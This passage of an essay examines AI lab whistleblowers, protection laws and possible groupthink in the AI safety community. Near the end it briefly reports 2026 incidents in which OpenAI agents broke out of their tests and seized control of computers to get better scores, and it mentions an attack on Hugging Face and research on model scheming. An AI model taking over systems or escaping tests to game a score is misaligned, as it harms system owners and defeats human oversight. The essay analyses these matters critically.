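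Some officials in Washington dislike the result, and told Curi that the companies are hard to negotiate with because they oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. A source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. The complaint is reasonable if a company breaks a promise because its staff object. But if it changes its mind after hearing a better argument or learning something about its models, it is responding to criticism as critics hope, even if this inconveniences a negotiator.

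Employees have also objected without success. Before May 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work, as Lau and Frame (2026) report in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon anyway, along with seven other companies. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees had objected to a military contract called Project Maven, and the company decided not to renew it. The outcomes may have differed because more employees objected in 2018, but politics may also have played a part. By 2026, refusing the Pentagon was risky, and Google's competitors were willing to do the work.

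### People who are easier to replace

Most people who work on AI, including testers, policy staff, junior engineers and the contractors who grade models' answers, do not have rival companies competing to hire them. In September 2025 Wired reported that the contracting firm GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and working conditions. Some of the workers believed the layoffs were retaliation. The case suggests that contractors have little protection when they complain about anything, though these workers were not objecting to the dangers of AI.

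A senior title is not enough to protect an employee either. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. The three researchers dismissed in October were prominent and could probably have found other jobs easily. Their scarce skills may have protected them while they criticised OpenAI's policies, but not once the company suspected a leak.

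Less sought-after staff can make up for weak bargaining power by acting together. They can sign the same letter as famous colleagues, or ask someone who is hard to replace to raise a concern for them. They also have information that senior people lack. A contractor who reads hundreds of a model's answers a day may notice a fault before the researcher who designed the model.

In an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, a commercial agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*).

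These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many people answered, how the agency found them and whom it counted as an AI worker. The term might cover both engineers at a frontier lab and sales staff at a firm that resells a chatbot. The question also covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so someone who once kept quiet about an inflated sales claim would count towards a headline about safety.

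Even if the 82% figure is accurate, AI might not differ from other industries. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several other industries for "An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence" (2003), and 85% recalled at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. An informative survey would have to ask similar workers outside AI the same question, and also ask how serious the unspoken concern was.

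### What the law covers

A lab can lawfully build a model whose reasoning nobody can read, or release one after a week of testing. An employee who warns about either decision may have no protection, because most American whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. New York's law is an exception. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, but private employees have no general equivalent.

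California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier AI labs from punishing covered employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The law also protects employees who report that a lab has broken SB 53, and it requires the largest labs to provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

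But SB 53's special protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess or deal with critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger would have to rely on California's general law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. A danger likely to injure 40 people would not meet SB 53's threshold.

Since August 2026 the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They may report inside the company or to an authority, and may go public if neither acts in time or if the public is in imminent danger. An employer who punishes someone after a protected report must prove that the report was not the reason.

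A European employee still has to be reporting a breach to be protected. The AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful general models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, so some dangerous conduct is a breach. But the Act mostly excludes research and testing done before a product reaches the market, and the Hugging Face attack came out of a test. A researcher in San Francisco would also struggle to use European law against an American employer.

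The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do the most to close the gap in protection for people who report lawful but dangerous conduct. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, citing restrictive severance and secrecy agreements. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Someone who suffered retaliation could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

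The table applies the three laws to a risk assessor at a frontier lab. The answers are approximate, because courts have had little or no chance to interpret these rules.

| What she does | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Proposed US Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her manager that the lab hid an incident it had a legal duty to report | Protected | Protected if the duty comes from the AI Act | Protected if the duty is federal or the danger is serious |
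| Warns a government authority that a lawful new design will make models harder to monitor | Only if she can point to a specific catastrophic danger | Only if the lab is failing in a duty to reduce risks | Protected if the danger is "substantial and specific" |
| Sends test logs to an outside evaluator without permission | Not protected | Usually not protected | Not protected |
| Goes to a newspaper after the authorities ignore her report | Not protected | Protected if she reported a breach | Not protected |

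A warning about a new design may be too general for any of these laws to cover, because the person giving it often cannot say what accident she expects. The early warnings that could do the most good are usually the least specific.

The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Congress had not passed the Act by early November. In late September Grassley tried to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, whose final contents Congress was still debating at the start of December. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and they have promised more scrutiny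 of AI companies.

A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken existing protections. It would set federal safety rules for the most powerful models and replace state frontier-safety laws, including California's, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, has since been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

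Neither American measure protects an employee who speaks to an outside evaluator without permission, although the labs now invite evaluators in. The labs could remove much of this risk by agreeing in writing that staff may answer any question an evaluator asks, except on a few listed subjects, such as model designs, that need approval first.

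## Agreement among people worried about AI

Many of the people who warn about AI have known one another for years and depend on the same few donors. They also have a good deal of influence over the companies that worry them. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded partly out of concern about safety, and many of the outsiders who now check the labs' work come from the same circles. If insulation and shared views can keep an AI company from seeing its faults, they can also keep its critics from seeing their own.

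### Group polarisation

When people who already lean the same way discuss a subject, they tend to end up further in that direction, which psychologists call group polarisation. Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization* describes the classic experiment, in which Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni (1969) had about 140 male secondary school students discuss General de Gaulle and Americans. The students already liked de Gaulle and had a poor opinion of Americans, and both attitudes were stronger after the discussions.

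The median member's view before a discussion is the best predictor of which way a group will move. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* explains that American groups became bolder after discussion and Taiwanese groups became more cautious because the Americans had been more willing to take risks beforehand.

A group can be right to hold a more extreme view after a discussion than its members held before. Suppose three researchers each start from a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and each finds evidence that doubles the odds, raising their estimate to about 10%. If they meet and their evidence is independent, they should multiply the original odds by eight, which gives about 30%. This would look like polarisation, but they would only have combined their evidence. If their evidence all came from the same essay, they should stay at 10%. And if three uninvited researchers had equally strong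 evidence on the other side, the right estimate for all six would be 5%.

A community can also hold extreme views because of self-selection, where the people who join already agree. One could distinguish these explanations by following applicants to a training programme such as MATS, which prepares people for careers in AI safety and rejects most applicants. If applicants already think the danger is great, self-selection explains much of the agreement. If worry grows more over the next year among those who narrowly got in than among those who narrowly missed, membership changed them. If it grows equally in both groups, they were probably responding to the same news.

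Members could still change their views because they see good evidence that outsiders lack, so it matters what they read and hear. Sunstein (2000) notes that the discussion groups run by the political scientist James Fishkin do not systematically polarise, and attributes this to the materials that participants receive on each issue. A safety programme could likewise assign the best sceptical work alongside warnings about AI.

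### Criticism from inside and outside

An interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts whether their community had made big mistakes. Nine thought it had relied too much on abstract arguments. Evan Hubinger defended the early theoretical work, pointing out that researchers then had no capable models to experiment on. Eight experts called the community too insular, and four said too few members think for themselves. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people are "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". If so, part of the agreement may be an information cascade. Five thought it was probably bad that people worried about AI had helped create the leading labs. Because the interviewer asked about mistakes, the answers don't show how the experts would weigh them against the community's successes.

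Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the community's funding and personal ties. Much of the money comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do as much good as possible. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, and is also Transformer's main funder. METR, whose staff now work inside Anthropic as evaluators, has hired people from the labs and from organisations close to its donors. Many researchers publish on their own forums instead of in journals. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, has collected their reasons, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

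Transformer warns that people in a bubble may mistake groupthink for truth. The article gives good evidence of insulation, but a critic alleging groupthink has to name a decision, such as one by a funder. In 2017 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, granted OpenAI $30 million, and the funder's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The announcement disclosed that he was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister and shared a house with Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, both of whom advised the funder. The disclosure let outsiders judge the conflict of interest, but to show groupthink, a critic would also need evidence that people at the funder suppressed doubts about the grant.

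### Paying for criticism

In 2022 the effective altruism movement held a contest for criticism of itself. The judges received 341 entries and gave $120,000 to 31 of them. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review that questioned central assumptions in Ajeya Cotra's influential forecast of when AI will match human abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz won $1,000 for *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, in which he praised the organisers for paying for public criticism but asked which kinds they had signalled they would not reward.

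Another winner, Michael Nielsen, described a habit he called "EA judo". If a critic shows that the movement is doing something badly, members reply that fixing it would make the movement more effective, so the critic has really argued for effective altruism. This makes it easy to accept small corrections, but it means hardly any objection can count against the basic idea. One judge, who read 170 entries, wrote that most made the same points, some dating back to 2011. He thought this could mean either that the movement ignores its critics or that the critics don't read its replies.

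The contest's clearest effects were on charity rather than AI. One entry argued that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had overestimated how long the benefits of treating children for worms last. GiveWell agreed that it should take more account of this, and said that doing so earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million. GiveWell also ran its own contest, and expected the entries to shift some money between programmes but probably not to change which programmes it recommended. Critics in both contests wanted it to calculate the full uncertainty of its estimates. It promised to publish more about uncertainty, was slow to do so, and explained why it would not base its decisions on calculations of uncertainty. This still counts as uptake of criticism, because GiveWell gave its reasons.

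The judges gave no prize to one entry that now looks important. On 31 August 2022 a pseudonymous writer argued that the movement depended too heavily on Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and had a motive to protect his reputation. One judge later listed the essay among those worth reading. FTX collapsed in November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The writer had not alleged fraud, and professional investors missed it too. But the conflict of interest was visible at the time, and if the movement had taken the essay seriously, it could at least have planned for losing his funding.

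### Three surveys and three questions

The safety community often cites surveys to show that its worries are widespread among AI researchers, and its critics cite other surveys to show that they aren't. The results seem to conflict mainly because the surveys' questions were different.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and journals | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power? | Half said 5% or more |
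| Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
| O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?* | 3,718 authors of papers on AI and related subjects | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |

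A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation, which she sees every day, as her main worry. Similarly, most homeowners would name the roof, the damp or the mortgage as their main worry about their house, and perhaps three in 100 would name fire. But nearly all would agree that homeowners should be concerned about fire, and most have paid for insurance against it.

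The open question that O'Donovan and colleagues asked also spread the replies across 51 categories, and the most common, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. A further 4.0% of replies concerned aligning or controlling AI, and 1.0% concerned people losing control over their lives to it. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 8.4% of replies, since coders could put one reply in several categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", though she still sees the replies as a corrective to talk of extinction.

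Rating questions have the opposite fault. They raise a subject that respondents may seldom think about, and agreeing takes no effort. In Field's survey, 43% also agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, but a reader who saw only one of the figures would be misled.

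A question about probability makes people give a number whether or not they have thought about it. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a narrower version of their question, about extinction or loss of power caused by humans' inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, although the narrower event cannot be more likely. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part because many of the questions took the perspective of people who fear extinction. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers share that fear.

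The people who wrote the questions had their own leanings. Grace's organisation has received money from effective altruist funders, while O'Donovan and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public. All three surveys had low response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who began the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. The surveys were also all conducted before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some respondents' views.

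### Familiarity and belief

Field surveyed experts to find out why they disagree about AI risk, and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its owners can always switch off, and thought that others overstate the risks. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. This second view was more common among respondents who knew AI safety concepts. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on.

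Field suggests that some sceptics haven't read the research. But people who find the arguments convincing are also more likely to keep reading them. Vaccine researchers and astrologers both know more about their subjects than outsiders do, and both are surer that what they study works. A link between familiarity and belief therefore doesn't show which group AI safety researchers resemble. In addition, most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

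Field gave his respondents a short text to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their views hardly changed. That is a weak test, but the Forecasting Research Institute ran a stronger one, described in "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" (2024), in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not spent eight weeks considering one another's arguments. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither estimate had changed much. The sceptics had by then heard the worried group's arguments, so ignorance of them cannot explain why the two groups still disagreed.

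### How much the replies prove

Defenders of the safety community can point out that it publishes criticism of itself, as the contest and the interviews show. METR has also published results that its circle might not have expected, such as the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. A group protecting a belief in fast progress would have been tempted to drop that study.

The community also disagrees sharply about strategy. Three of the 17 experts thought that campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, while one supported it. Some members join the labs to influence them, and others think that doing so brings the danger closer. Most of these disagreements are among people who assume that very powerful AI is coming and could be disastrous.

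The strongest evidence against the charge of groupthink comes from the incidents of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests much as some people had warned that agents would. The agents seized control of computers to get a better score, which fits instrumental convergence, but they do not seem to have been trying to survive or gain power.

How much the attack on Hugging Face should change someone's mind depends on how likely sceptics thought such an attack was. Suppose someone gives the community's larger theory a 5% chance of being right. If an attack like this by 2026 was 80% likely if the theory is right and 20% likely if it is wrong, she should now give the theory about a 17% chance. But a sceptic such as Cal Newport can say that careless engineering made an attack likely anyway. If it was 60% likely even if the theory is wrong, she should raise her estimate only to about 7%.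 The calculation would be more informative if both sides had written down their figures before July.

Written forecasts would help to tell a group that was right from one that merely agreed, as long as the group recorded its failures too. So would checking whether people with no ties to the group reach the same conclusion from their own evidence, as happened with the separate temperature records in climate science. If the group can correct itself, some members should have changed their minds about things that mattered to them.

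In "Lessons from a Chimp", Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers would not want, with 1970s efforts to teach apes language. They warn that a close-knit group of worried researchers may read too much into a model's behaviour. Herbert Terrace, one of the ape researchers, had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could make sentences. After studying the videotapes, he concluded that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made, and he published that conclusion in 1979. Researchers who think they have caught a model scheming could give the full transcripts to a colleague who doubts it, and publish that colleague's interpretation beside their own.
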